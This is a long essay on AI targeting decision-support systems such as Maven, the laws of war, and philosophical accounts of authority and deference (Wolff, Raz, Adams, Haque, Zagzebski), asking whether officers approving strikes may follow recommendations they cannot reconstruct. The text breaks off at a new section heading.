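# Deference to AI targeting systems and the abdication of lethal judgment

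## AI targeting recommendations and the person who approves them

A targeting decision-support system is software that analyses intelligence and recommends, ranks or flags targets for a person, who decides whether to attack. The armed forces of the United States, Israel and Ukraine use such systems, and China's are experimenting with them. Their spread raises the question of how far the person approving a strike should defer to the software. The older debate about "killer robots" mostly passed over this question because it concerned machines that attack without anyone's approval. The person approving the strike is usually an officer who is legally responsible for it, but much of the analysis she relies on comes from the system, and she often has neither the time nor the means to check it. Some people think she should follow the system wherever it is more reliable than she is. Others think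 she should not hand over a decision to kill, however reliable the system is.

### What the software takes in and puts out

The literature has no agreed definition of these systems. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes them by six functions. The software takes in data and keeps it in a continuously updated store. It uses that store to generate information suited to a particular user, and lets users build their own displays. It automates some of the steps that carry out a decision, shares the store with other units, and connects directly to existing military systems so nobody has to retype anything.

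The inputs are sensor reports, imagery, intelligence reports, the positions of friendly units, weather, supply data, orders, military chat channels, commercial data feeds and social media. The output depends on the user. An air defender sees objects in the sky that might be threats, along with the units that could intercept them. An artillery officer at a corps headquarters sees likely threats, a suggested order for attacking them and the units best placed to do it.

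Most AI output that matters for targeting is a detection, a confidence score or a ranked list. A detection is a label on a piece of data, such as a mark on a satellite image where a model has classified a shape as a missile launcher. A confidence score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that expresses how strongly the model's calculations favour the label. A score of 0.94 means a 94 per cent chance of being right only if labels with that score are correct about 94 times in 100, and someone has to test whether they are. A ranked list sorts many candidate targets by priority.

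Rosen and Anderson-Samways's policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems* describes an imagined case in which analysts ask the system for targets in their area. It combines intercepted calls between enemy commanders, satellite images of hidden vehicles and posts by local civilians about unusual troop movements, and it returns a ranked list. Each entry includes a confidence level, its sources and a collateral damage estimate, which is a forecast of harm to nearby civilians and buildings. An analyst picks a target and asks for strike options, and the software pairs available aircraft or launchers with suitable munitions. New intelligence then indicates that the target is about to move, so the analyst asks for options that use only what is already in position. The only munition available has a larger blast radius, so the software produces a new damage estimate. The analyst, the commander and a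 military lawyer weigh the added risk to civilians against the chance that the target escapes.

The three people at the end of that story do deliberate about something real, but by then the software has settled which candidates they see, in what order and with which weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways conclude that such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it", and reject the assumption that a human signature at the end preserves human judgment. The objection that a human staff has always done the same, since no general reads the raw intercepts, has some force. But a general can ask a staff officer why one target ranks above another and judge the officer by the answer, which is harder to do with a score.

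### From detection to strike

Western militaries commonly divide an attack on a fleeting target into six steps, known by the initials F2T2EA:

1. Find: pick out a possible target in the incoming data.
2. Fix: establish what it is and where it is.
3. Track: keep hold of it as it moves.
4. Target: choose a weapon, estimate the collateral damage, check the law and the rules of engagement, and get approval.
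5. Engage: fire.
6. Assess: find out what the strike did.

The officer's approval falls at the end of the fourth step. Other people make smaller choices before it, such as whether to accept a detection or put a candidate forward. Software can also be used before and after her approval. It speeds up finding and fixing, and one function that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe is writing target assignments and sending them to the firing units once someone has decided.

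Autonomous weapons differ from systems that recommend targets for a person to approve. The main American policy on autonomous weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

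The border between those two is blurry. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, imagines a brigade launching a drone swarm at a particular tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the formation has scattered for cover. The definitions do not settle whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to it.

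A decision-support system has no weapon to release, so it is neither an autonomous nor a semi-autonomous weapon. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the directive covers those weapons but not software that generates target recommendations. In July 2026 the Pentagon was partway through a 90-day review of the directive, and Tan urged it to include the AI tools that now perform or advise on work before and after a weapon fires.

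### How widely militaries use them

The best-known example is the US military's Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first experimented with it in August 2020, and the test did not go especially well. By 2022, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 20 people using Maven did targeting work that had taken 2,000 in Iraq in 2003. This comparison measures labour, not whether the 20 chose their targets better or worse than the 2,000 had.

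Maven had 20,000 active users in 2025 and about 50,000 in January 2026. Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, followed, and by September the number had passed 100,000. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports this from a conference where two senior Pentagon officials spoke. In October the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine in April 2026 that allows more use of AI in choosing targets.

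Harper quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who credited Maven with helping American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of Epic Fury, or about 342 a day. The software may have proposed a given target, or it may only have put one that an analyst had found on a shared map, and the total does not separate the two.

Capacity is well above that figure. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) cites Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's figures of more than 179 data feeds into Maven and a rise from around 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 after large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, were added. Looking at each of 5,000 targets for a minute and a half would take 125 hours of work a day. A headquarters could staff that, but not anything like a fresh investigation of each target.

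American commanders insist that people still make the decision. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," Admiral Brad Cooper wrote in March 2026, in a post that also praised AI for reducing hours of work to seconds. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* reports the same assurance from other military leaders; the "kill chain" is the series of steps from detection to strike. Critics doubt that people can keep this control at such speed. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) covers a September hearing in Washington where they argued that the machines may work too fast for the people who are supposed to check them.

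### What the law requires of every strike

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, places three legal duties on whoever approves an attack. The United States has never ratified it, but customary international law imposes the same basic duties on all states.

Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. For example, an attacker may target a military truck but not a civilian clinic. An attacker who is unsure whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one.

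Even when the target is lawful, proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. If a strike on a truck is likely to kill people in a clinic, for example, the commander has to weigh those deaths against the military advantage of destroying the truck that day, and there is no formula for converting one into the other.

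Precautions are the steps she must take to avoid getting the first two wrong. She must do everything feasible to verify that the truck is what it appears to be. She must choose weapons and timing that spare civilians where she can, perhaps by waiting for the truck to drive off, and she must call the attack off if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. The duty to verify falls on people, because the treaty assigns it to "those who plan or decide upon an attack".

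Under the "reasonable commander" standard, lawyers judge a commander's decision by what a reasonable person in her position would have concluded from the information available at the time. An honest mistake is therefore not automatically a violation. A machine's recommendation is part of that information, and the legal judgment depends heavily on how far it was reasonable to rely on it.

### The official formulas

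Governments use different phrases to describe the part a human must play. The American Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Britain asks for "appropriate human oversight", and NATO for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. In September 2025, forty-two states at the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons called for "meaningful human control". Campaigners for a treaty also use that phrase. According to the Harvard Human Rights Clinic, most of them want to ban autonomous weapons that inherently operate without such control or that target people, and to regulate the rest to ensure such control. The clinic and Human Rights Watch think the American directive falls short of this.

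None of the phrases comes with a test. Tan notes that "appropriate levels of human judgment" has no formal or agreed definition, and that American diplomats defended the vagueness in 2016 by saying the right level depends on the environment. That is partly fair, since a ship's crew facing an incoming missile cannot deliberate like a staff that has planned a strike for a week. But an officer who reads one number and presses a button has exercised some judgment and control, and the phrases provide no way to tell whether it was enough. The wording used by the American directive and the forty-two states was also written for weapons, so it applies to decision support only by analogy.

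### Ninety seconds

A 2026 article from The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, uses the story of a single strike to show what this leaves to the officer.

At 0247 a strike recommendation appears on an Australian commander's screen, produced by a model that a coalition partner supplied, with a confidence of 0.94. The target is one of seven on a list that the operations centre has been working on since the previous shift. The recommendation draws on a "pattern of life", a record of the target's movements and habits, which a partner intelligence cell compiled over sixteen hours. The commander has never met anyone in that cell. She has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, and her legal adviser, on the radio beside her, has thirty of those seconds to give his advice. The partner's legal officer is on a second radio.

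Her training included no procedure for this, so she makes one up. She asks her legal adviser whether they are operating to the partner's standard or to Australia's. He answers after two seconds. She asks the partner's intelligence staff a question, composing it as she speaks, then authorises the strike. The strike is clean and the collateral damage estimate holds, but she thinks about it for six months.

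The Cove reports that Australia's published doctrine has not chosen among the allied standards, and that in practice Australian commanders work to whichever standard the partner has built into the tool. All the standards rest on the same three legal duties, but The Cove finds that published Australian doctrine does not settle how any of these duties applies to an AI targeting recommendation.

It also says that she was lucky that the process she invented was the right one, and that the next commander's might not be. The clean result does not show that she decided well, because her ninety seconds could have gone exactly the same way, with the same two questions and the same 0.94, if the pattern of life had belonged to the wrong man.

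She could not have repeated any of the work behind the recommendation, however hard she looked. The partner cell spent sixteen hours on this one target, 640 times her ninety seconds, and that excludes the work of building and training the model. A longer window would have helped only a little, since she neither built the model nor had the means to audit it fully. She could refuse, and The Cove ends by reminding its readers that they can say no. But refusing every recommendation she cannot reconstruct would mean refusing nearly all of them, including those that would have spared civilians a worse-informed strike. If she is to use the system at all, she has to follow analysis she cannot redo, which leaves the question of what would make following it her own decision.

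## Practical authority: following another's judgment as one's own choice

Political philosophers have argued for more than fifty years about whether a person can do what someone else tells her and still act on her own decision. Most were thinking of governments, a few of armies, and hardly any of machines. They use the term "practical authority" for the standing to give people reasons for action, or duties, by directing them. An officer who follows a targeting system's recommendation without being able to reconstruct the reasoning behind it is in some ways like a citizen who obeys a law she would not have written, and much of what philosophers have said about the citizen also applies to the officer.

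### Wolff's argument against all authority

In *The Conflict Between Authority and Autonomy* (1970), Robert Paul Wolff denies that an autonomous person can accept anyone's authority. He defines authority as the right to command and the right to be obeyed. A thief with a gun has power over his victim but no authority, since the victim has no obligation to hand over the wallet. On Wolff's definition, a person obeys only when she does what someone else says because they say it. If she carries out an order because she sees that it is right, she is not obeying it.

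Autonomy is the condition of taking full responsibility for one's actions. That takes work, because a responsible person has to find things out, reflect on her motives, predict what will happen and criticise her principles. In steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Anyone who has free will and can reason has a continuing obligation to take responsibility for what she does.
2. Taking responsibility means making the final decision about what to do, on her own judgment of what she ought to do.
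3. Accepting someone's authority means doing what he commands because he commands it, which treats his decision as final.
4. So nobody can accept authority and also meet the obligation to be autonomous.
5. So no person or state has a right to obedience that an autonomous person could acknowledge.

Wolff accepts that this makes him an anarchist, though a mild one. He would still comply with most laws, for the same reasons he complies with British law on holiday in Britain. On a sinking ship he would do what the captain said about the lifeboats, because ignoring the captain would cause chaos. He would do the same if a passenger had started giving orders and everyone was following them.

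Wolff also lets an autonomous person take advice, provided she works out for herself whether it is good. She may learn about her obligations as a mathematician learns from other mathematicians, by following a proof she did not think of, but not as people learn from an explorer, by accepting his account of places they cannot see. A confidence score is much more like the explorer's account. But Wolff's restriction concerns moral obligations, so an officer could presumably take it on trust that a shape is a missile launcher and then decide for herself whether to attack it. This is harder when the output is a ranked list of targets, since a ranking already includes a view about what matters most.

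One of Wolff's own examples weakens his argument. He says that a patient who puts himself in a doctor's hands reasonably gives up his autonomy about his health, and he even wonders whether, in a world of technical expertise, it is ever reasonable not to. If the obligation in the first step can yield to a doctor's knowledge, it is unclear why it should never yield to a government's or a headquarters'. Two of Wolff's remarks still count against the officer giving up autonomy easily. He says that people who give up their autonomy remain responsible for what they do, and that a person may submit to every command except those requiring certain acts she refuses to perform, "such as killing".

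### Raz's service conception

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the most influential reply. In *The Problem of Authority*, he describes his problem as "the possible justification of subjecting one's will to that of another". Under his solution, the four-part service conception, authority is justified when following it helps people do what they already have reason to do.

According to the dependence thesis, an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. A headquarters that orders a strike should base the order on what its officers would have had to weigh anyway, such as the danger the target poses and the families living next to it.

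Under the normal justification thesis, one person normally has authority over another if the second is likely to comply better with the reasons that apply to her by accepting the first person's directives as binding and trying to follow them than by trying to follow those reasons directly. Parry and Viehoff's *Instrumental Authority and Its Challenges* lists the ways Raz thinks directives can help. An authority may coordinate many people, spare them the effort of deliberating, know more than they do, or bypass the biases that distort their thinking.

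The test is comparative, so an authority can pass it and still make mistakes. Suppose an officer has to identify which of 100 vehicles are military. She gets 12 wrong on her own and 5 wrong if she follows a specialist intelligence cell. She does better by following the cell, even if its 5 mistakes include some vehicles she would have got right. She would do better still by following it except when it is wrong, but she may have no way to tell when that is.

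Pre-emption is the claim that an authority's directive replaces the person's own reasons rather than being weighed alongside them. *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority* (Star and Delmas, 2011) illustrates this with a speed limit. A driver who accepts the limit drives no faster than the sign allows, rather than working out the fastest safe speed and counting the sign as one more consideration. In Raz's terms, the directive gives her a first-order reason to do as it says and an exclusionary reason, which is a second-order reason not to act on certain reasons for doing otherwise. The officer with the 100 vehicles has reason to treat the cell's judgments this way if her hunches are no guide to which disagreements the cell has got wrong, because acting on a hunch against the cell is then more likely to add a mistake than to remove one.

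The last part, the independence condition, limits the other three. Authority fails where deciding for oneself matters more than deciding correctly. Choosing friends or a profession is an obvious case, since even an excellent adviser should not dictate the choice. Whether a decision to kill also falls under this condition is a separate dispute.

### Judging whom to follow

Raz answers Wolff without playing down autonomy. In an early essay quoted in *The Service Conception* (Kirby, 2017), he says that reason never justifies giving up the right and duty to act on one's own judgment of what ought to be done, all things considered. But the things to consider include second-order reasons. A person who follows someone because she judges that she will do better that way is acting on her own judgment. Raz later writes that it is "one's own judgment which directs one to recognize the authority of another".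 On this view, Wolff's second step is wrong if it means that she must settle every question on its own merits. Raz says that anarchists assume this without arguing for it.

For the targeting officer, this separates the choice about a single target from the reliance decision, which is about whether to follow the system, on what questions and under what conditions. Suppose she has looked into how the system performs on vehicles like these and has good grounds to think she will make fewer mistakes by following it. She can then act on a recommendation she cannot reconstruct and still be the author of her decision, as Wolff wanted, in the sense that it rests on reasons she accepts, she could have refused, and she answers for it.

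Kirby points out that this reply works only if the person believes, on decent grounds, that the authority meets Raz's conditions. Raz seems to require this belief where he says that people must be able to know who has authority over them, but not where he discusses what a government that promotes the good life owes to citizens with false beliefs about it. Without the requirement, a person could be under an authority she had never thought about, and no judgment of hers would have led her to it. Raz's answer to Wolff therefore does not cover an officer who follows recommendations because they appear on the screen and everyone on the shift follows them, even though she may well make fewer mistakes than she would alone.

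Gur (2024), in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, argues that even a successful reply leaves some of the tension in place, because one aspect of a person's autonomy gives way to another. The officer still judges whom to follow, but gives up her own judgment about the van. Gur also cites the psychologist Stanley Milgram's view that the most far-reaching consequence of submitting to authority is that people stop feeling responsible, and names military settings as a place where this danger typically arises. Raz's argument concerns what would justify following an authority and does not prevent that loss of feeling. An officer could decide carefully in January to rely on the system and by June regard the strikes as the system's doing.

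### Advice and command

Wolff and Raz are both concerned with commands, and a targeting system does not issue any. In *The Relational Conception of Practical Authority*, Adams distinguishes commands from advice by how the recipient is expected to respond. Advice is an invitation, which she accepts or declines by her own standards. A command requires her to comply whether or not she agrees: "Commands do not invite, commands impose." An employee may decline a colleague's request to come to a meeting because she has other work, but if her boss tells her to come, she is required to go however busy she is.

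Advice and command also differ in who bears responsibility. Someone who gives bad advice may deserve some blame, but the person who chose to act on it is ultimately responsible. A commander takes on responsibility for what her subordinates do on her orders. In Adams's view, this does not make the subordinates less responsible, because responsibility is not a fixed quantity to be shared out.

A ranked list with confidence scores is at most advice, so an officer who rejects its top entry isn't disobeying anyone. If she has a duty to follow it, the duty comes from people, such as a commander who orders her to work from the list or a headquarters that requires staff to treat every detection above 0.9 as confirmed. Raz's test then applies to the headquarters and its rule. The result depends partly on how reliable the software is, but using the same 0.9 threshold in open desert and in a crowded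 city may be a bad rule even if the software is excellent in the desert. The Australian commander in The Cove's story had no such procedure, so nobody had ordered her to trust the 0.94, and she was responsible for what she made of the advice in the ninety seconds she had.

An order can give units a reason to act that the reliability of its source alone cannot. If two artillery units choose freely from the same target list, both may fire at one launcher and leave another untouched. An order dividing the list gives each unit a reason to keep to its share, even if it would have chosen differently.

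Adams also requires an authority to understand and accept the responsibility that comes with command. Someone who refuses that responsibility has no authority, however well qualified she is otherwise. Whether an institution meets this condition depends more on its rules and its means of holding people to account than on the character of any one official. An armed force that required its officers to follow the software, and then treated every bad strike as the approving officer's personal error, would not meet it. Its officers might still have good reason to follow the software, but they would have no duty to the force to do so.

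### Whether the software could hold authority itself

Under Raz's normal justification thesis, a source's authority depends on how well people do by following it, so a machine could have authority. Adams reports the worry that Raz's theory would put people under the authority of reliable computers, along with personal trainers and cooking instructors.

Star and Delmas examine an exchange between Raz and Stephen Darwall, who thinks this shows what is wrong with the theory. On Darwall's account, authority exists only between parties who can make claims on each other and hold each other responsible. Authority, valid demands, accountability and the special kind of reason that a demand creates always occur together, and superior knowledge or good results alone cannot produce any of them. His example is an alarm clock with a recorded voice that says "You must get out of bed now!" The sleeper may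 do well to treat this as a binding order, but the clock has no standing to demand anything of her and cannot hold her to account if she goes back to sleep. Darwall thinks the same would be true of a person hired to stand by the bed and give the order.

Raz replied that the two of them were doing different things. He wanted to explain the power to impose new duties, which governments claim over citizens and parents over children, and he denied that this power must include standing to hold people accountable. Star and Delmas agree with him and go further. They suspect that people resist the idea of an authoritative life coach because people usually don't know what is best for another adult. If a teacher did know, and her student had good grounds to believe it, they think that he ought to follow her and that this is enough to give her authority, whether or not anyone could blame him for refusing.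 They would extend this even to the alarm clock. On their "minimalist" conception, the problem of authority is to determine when a person should be subject to directives from outside herself, and even the fact that a stranger is in pain counts as a directive.

A reliable targeting system could have authority in that sense, but the sense is very thin. It would mean only that the officer has good reason to do as the system recommends, and good advice can give her that too. It would not mean that she owes compliance to anyone, or that anyone answers for the recommendation. When the recommendation is to kill someone, it matters a great deal whether somebody answers for it, and for that reason Adams's fuller account seems the better one to use here. It has four conditions:

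- Duty: the person already has a duty weighty enough to override her right to decide for herself.
- Precedence: she is more likely to fulfil it by following the other's commands than by following her own judgment.
- Acceptance: the other understands and accepts the responsibility of command.
- Trustworthiness: the other is competent, and committed to the right reasons, to a degree that matches what is at stake.

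In Adams's example, a hiker and a doctor find badly injured strangers far from help. The hiker must do as the doctor says, because the hiker has a duty to help and the doctor knows how, means well and accepts responsibility for directing her. If a targeting system takes the doctor's place, the duty remains, since the officer must try to spare civilians, and the precedence condition may also hold. The acceptance condition fails because the software does not accept responsibility for the killing it recommends. The trustworthiness condition is at best half met, because the software may be competent, but any commitment to the right reasons has to come from the people who built it and run it. The four conditions do not explicitly exclude machines, so a future one that truly understood and accepted responsibility might meet them.

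A source that fails these conditions can still be useful. Adams imagines a government that does not recognise its responsibilities to its citizens and so lacks authority over them. The citizens may still have to follow its rules on storing industrial chemicals, because the rules are a good guide to safe storage. A reliable targeting system can be a good guide in the same way.

A targeting system can also have power without authority, like Wolff's thief. Lazar (2024) suggests in *Automatic Authorities* that a system very likely has power over people if it can substantially affect them, could do otherwise and is not under someone else's effective control. If people do control it, they have the power and the system is their tool. A system that issues recommendations faster than anyone can supervise them is close to being outside effective control. An officer may then find it very hard to go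 against the system, but that difficulty does not give her a duty to comply.

### Obedience as a habit

Quigley (2023), in *Against Deference to Authority*, accepts much of Raz's account of authority but rejects its exclusionary reasons. Raz thinks authority varies from person to person. A pharmacologist need not defer to the law about which drugs are safe, since she knows the subject, although she should defer on other subjects. Quigley points out that someone with no expertise can also know better in a single case, because she happens to have one relevant piece of information. He calls this accidental expertise, and nobody can predict where it will occur. To find out whether she is under authority in a given case, a person therefore has to ask whether the directive is worth following and act on the answer, which exclusionary reasons were supposed to make unnecessary.

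In one of Quigley's cases, a reasonable travel ban during a pandemic divides the country into districts. A person lives near a district boundary, and someone she loves, who lives a few streets away on the other side, has an unrelated illness and cannot get proper care. She is no expert on travel restrictions and accepts the state's general authority over them. Quigley thinks that she should obviously cross the boundary, and that an unqualified exclusionary reason would forbid it. He also thinks that any exception broad enough to let her through leaves people unable to tell where authority stops.

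He proposes a habit of obedience instead. A habit is automatic but trainable. It saves time and can reduce bias, but it allows some mistakes that reflection would have caught. The person sets the habit aside when a "red light" prompts them to stop and think.

Accidental expertise must be common in war. A lieutenant who knows nothing about image classification may know that the white van at the crossroads delivers bread, because she has bought some from it. If the recommendation to strike the van excluded her other reasons, she would have to disregard what she knows about it. Under Quigley's proposal she would stop, and the law already requires an attacker to call off a strike once it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Raz has a partial reply, since he allows some exceptions for clear mistakes.

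But it is strange to recommend a habit to someone who is worried about surrendering her judgment. The habit helps only if warning signs appear when they should and she notices them, and an officer approving her fortieth recommendation of the night may no longer notice them. The habit can still be her own if she chose to train it and keeps checking that it serves her well. That makes her decision about whether to rely on the system even more important.

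### The laws of war as a service

Philosophers have come closest to this problem, in the case of killing, in a debate about the laws of war. The legal philosopher Adil Haque applied Raz's theory to those laws in *Law and Morality at War* (2017), and Parry and Viehoff wrote a detailed reply. Haque starts from a mismatch between law and morality. The law forbids soldiers on both sides to target civilians and does not generally forbid them to target enemy soldiers. Many philosophers think morality does not treat the two sides alike, because soldiers who resist an aggressor have done nothing to lose their right not to be killed, while some civilians on the aggressor's side may have lost theirs by contributing to the attack. Philosophers call people who have lost this right through their own conduct "liable".

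Haque thinks that soldiers should follow the law anyway, because they are bad at judging who is liable. They know little about the individuals in front of them, and fear, hatred and overconfidence distort how they use what they know. A soldier who follows the law will sometimes spare a liable civilian or kill a soldier who was not liable, but he will kill wrongly less often than if he judged each person for himself. Even a soldier on the unjust side, who on this view wrongs everyone he kills, commits less serious wrongs if the law keeps him from attacking civilians. The law therefore meets Raz's test for soldiers on both sides.

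The argument for following a targeting system has the same structure as the argument for following the law: people judge badly whom to attack, they would kill fewer people wrongfully if they followed an outside source, and so they should let that source decide. Although the law is a public rule that anyone can examine and the system's output is a verdict about one vehicle, much of Parry and Viehoff's reply applies to both arguments.

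### Better than unaided is not enough

Parry and Viehoff mainly object that Haque compares too few options. He asks whether soldiers do better by following the law than by using their own judgment. Parry and Viehoff say that he must also consider any other method that would make up for the same weaknesses in soldiers' judgment.

In one example, Dean is an ambulance driver who gets excited at speed and endangers pedestrians. If he follows directions from Vicky, a radio controller, he takes quieter streets and the risk falls. If he listens to soothing music on headphones, he cannot hear Vicky, but he stays calm and the risk falls further. Dean does better with Vicky than on his own, yet it would be odd to say that he must obey her when the headphones are safer. Raz's later work supports this conclusion. He says that if two would-be authorities would each improve a person's decisions but she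 cannot follow both, only the better one binds her.

The alternative has to be one that Dean could manage with the faults he has, whether or not he will use it. He has no duty to obey Vicky even if he cannot be bothered to put the headphones on, because he would do better if he tried the music.

Parry and Viehoff suggest, against Haque, that soldiers on the just side might do better with a ban on attacking civilians that made an exception for those who were fairly clearly liable to attack. Soldiers who suspect that their own side is in the wrong might do better with a rule that considered the number of deaths, since killing very many innocent soldiers can be worse than killing a few innocent civilians. Haque could answer that frightened soldiers would misapply any such exception. That answer seems stronger than Parry and Viehoff allow, though it depends on how soldiers behave. Parry and Viehoff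 do not want to scrap the law, which may be well worth having if soldiers would behave worse without it. Each side may also spare the other's civilians partly because the other does the same.

For a targeting system, the objection means that the software must be compared with more than the officer's unaided judgment. Suppose that the officer with 100 vehicles still gets 12 wrong on her own and 5 wrong by following the software, but would get only 3 wrong if she also sent each recommendation to a second analyst who works from different imagery. The software's advantage over her unaided judgment then doesn't show that she should simply follow it. Waiting for another drone to pass over might also be better, as might holding fire in doubtful cases, although a launcher that she leaves alone may go on to kill people, and the comparison should include those deaths.

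With ninety seconds to decide, she may have none of these options, and then the software could be the best means she has. But her headquarters set the ninety-second limit, or accepted it from a partner, and could perhaps have paid for the second analyst. If it tests new software only against unaided officers, it makes the comparison that Parry and Viehoff reject. It may still be right to issue the software. Vicky is right to give Dean directions if he will never put on the headphones, even though he has no duty to follow them. Similarly, a headquarters that knows its staff will skip the second check does some good by giving them a better system.

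### What following does not excuse

A person may be to blame for the result of following an authority even if following it was the best she could do. Parry and Viehoff reach this conclusion while defending Haque against a possible objection. In their example, a private believes that his side's war is just, when it is seriously unjust. His general has a more precise idea of which enemy soldiers it is necessary to kill. The private will kill some of them if he obeys, and more if he follows his own judgment. The service argument implies that he should obey. Yet the enemy soldiers are innocent, and he has a duty not to kill any of them.

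Parry and Viehoff resolve this by asking what kind of failing the authority makes up for, and they compare two rescuers. Ben is walking on a beach when he sees three people drowning, two far out and one close in. A hidden sandbank leads to the far pair, but through no fault of his own Ben does not know where it is, so his only duty is to save the near swimmer. Then Old Rick arrives. He uses a wheelchair and cannot go in himself, but he knows the currents and can direct Ben safely to the far pair, though the near swimmer will drown in the meantime. Once Rick gives directions, Ben has a duty to save the two and no longer has a duty to save the third.

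Bella is the lifeguard on duty. She does not know about the sandbank either, but only because she was too lazy to attend the training session that covered it. If she had gone, she could have saved all three swimmers. She too should now follow Rick, and the third swimmer drowns. Unlike Ben, she has broken a duty to that swimmer. She is to blame for his death and owes compensation.

Rick's authority over Bella is "remedial", because it makes up for a failing that never excused her from her duty. Permission to follow a remedial authority affects only how she should deliberate. It does not cancel anyone else's rights or protect her from blame, claims for compensation or even defensive force. Parry and Viehoff think the general's authority over the private is also remedial. The private should let the general's orders guide him, but he still wrongs the people he kills. They think this is enough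 for Haque, who needs to show only that soldiers should let the law guide their choice of targets.

Suppose a headquarters dismissed its image analysts when it adopted a targeting system. One night an officer approves a strike on a van that the software has wrongly marked as a rocket carrier, a mistake any of the analysts would have caught. With the analysts gone, following the software may have been the best she could do, and better than her own guess. Even if its guidance was remedial, that settles only how she should have deliberated. The driver still had a right not to be killed, and his family has a claim to compensation. A military lawyer might nonetheless clear her, because the legal test is whether a commander acted reasonably on the information she had.

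How much blame she deserves is less certain, because Parry and Viehoff give no general account of which failings excuse a person from a duty. Ben's case is also an imperfect comparison, since he only lets someone drown, while she kills. But she did not dismiss the analysts, and if she had no way to get them back or to wait, she was no more to blame for her ignorance than Ben was for his. The people who dismissed them are in Bella's position, and most of the blame for the driver's death belongs to them.

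## Rational deference to a more reliable source

Before an officer can decide whether to strike a van, she has to judge what it is. Raz's theory is mainly about what she should do, but a targeting system mostly supplies evidence about what is out there. She may therefore first defer to it on a question of fact, such as whether the van is a rocket carrier. Deference here means replacing one's own judgment with a source's, or giving the source's judgment more weight, because one has reason to think the source is more reliable on that question.

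Philosophers disagree about how complete this deference should be. Some think that the verdict of a more reliable source should replace whatever the officer thought before. Others think that she should treat it as strong evidence and combine it with her own. The two policies come apart when the system marks a van as an enemy vehicle and she looks at the van and doubts it. (Whether she may take anyone's word on the moral question of killing the driver is a separate dispute.)

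### Believing on authority

In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Linda Zagzebski (2014) summarises her theory of belief on authority, which she modelled on Raz's theory of action. Its central claim, pre-emption, is that an authority's belief gives a person a reason to believe the same thing, and that this reason "replaces my other reasons" instead of adding to them. A person is justified in treating someone as an authority if she conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach a true belief, and avoid a false one, by believing what the authority believes than by working the matter out herself. In a second version of the test, she judges which belief is more likely to survive her own later reflection.

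Zagzebski thinks this follows from governing one's own mind well. Nobody can check that her eyes and her reasoning are reliable without using them, so everyone has to start by trusting them. Other people have much the same faculties, so it would be inconsistent to give theirs no trust. A careful person will notice that some people are better placed than she is to find the truth. Believing them is an exercise of her autonomy, much as following an authority was for Raz.

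Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, agrees that an authority's word can replace a person's other reasons for a belief, but denies that it can create reasons for belief as a government can create reasons for action. An expert can only pass on reasons she already has, and if she has no good ones, her word is misleading. An order dividing a target list gives each unit a new reason to keep to its share, but a model's score of 0.94 gives an officer no reason for belief beyond the evidence and testing behind it. If the model has learned to react to the colour of tarpaulins, an officer who trusts it is relying on that colour, even if she doesn't know it.

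In *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power*, McMyler (2014) doubts that a mere belief can have authority. Someone who copies her neighbour's gardening is not obeying the neighbour, who hasn't told her to do anything. He thinks authority requires the kind of act people perform to give others reasons, such as giving an order or telling someone that something is so. A box that a targeting system draws around a shape on a satellite image seems closer to the neighbour's gardening than to either of these, but the officer still has to decide how much weight to give it.

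### The track-record argument

The main argument for pre-emption comes from Raz, and Zagzebski applied it to belief. Take an officer who correctly judges whether a vehicle is an enemy one 70 per cent of the time, and a system that gets it right 90 per cent of the time. Their errors are independent, meaning that a vehicle which fools one of them is no more likely than any other to fool the other. Over 100 vehicles, both will on average be right about 63 (0.7 × 0.9 × 100). The system alone will be right about 27, the officer alone about 7, and neither about the last 3. The argument then runs as follows:

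1. If she always adopts the system's verdict, she is right about 90 vehicles.
2. If she gives the system extra weight but sometimes sticks to her own view, the result depends on the 34 vehicles over which they differ. Say she keeps her own view on half of these, with nothing to tell her which half. She gives up 13.5 right answers to gain 3.5, and ends up right about 80.
3. So half measures leave her worse off than the system, and she can match it only by letting its verdict replace hers every time.

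The second step assumes that she has no evidence about which half, but an officer who has bought bread from the van does have some. Defenders of pre-emption can reply that the system then has no authority for her about that van. But this reply faces Quigley's objection to Raz that she would have to ask each time whether she might know better.

Keren accepts pre-emption itself but raises a different objection to the argument. A person who suspends judgment in some of the cases where she and the authority differ can have a lower rate of error than the authority, but she also holds fewer true beliefs. In an ordinary quiz she would do better to defer, since the authority is usually right when they differ. But an officer who suspends judgment about a van does not strike it, and whether that is better than deferring depends on the consequences of wrongly striking the van and of wrongly sparing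 it.

### Adding the verdict to one's own evidence

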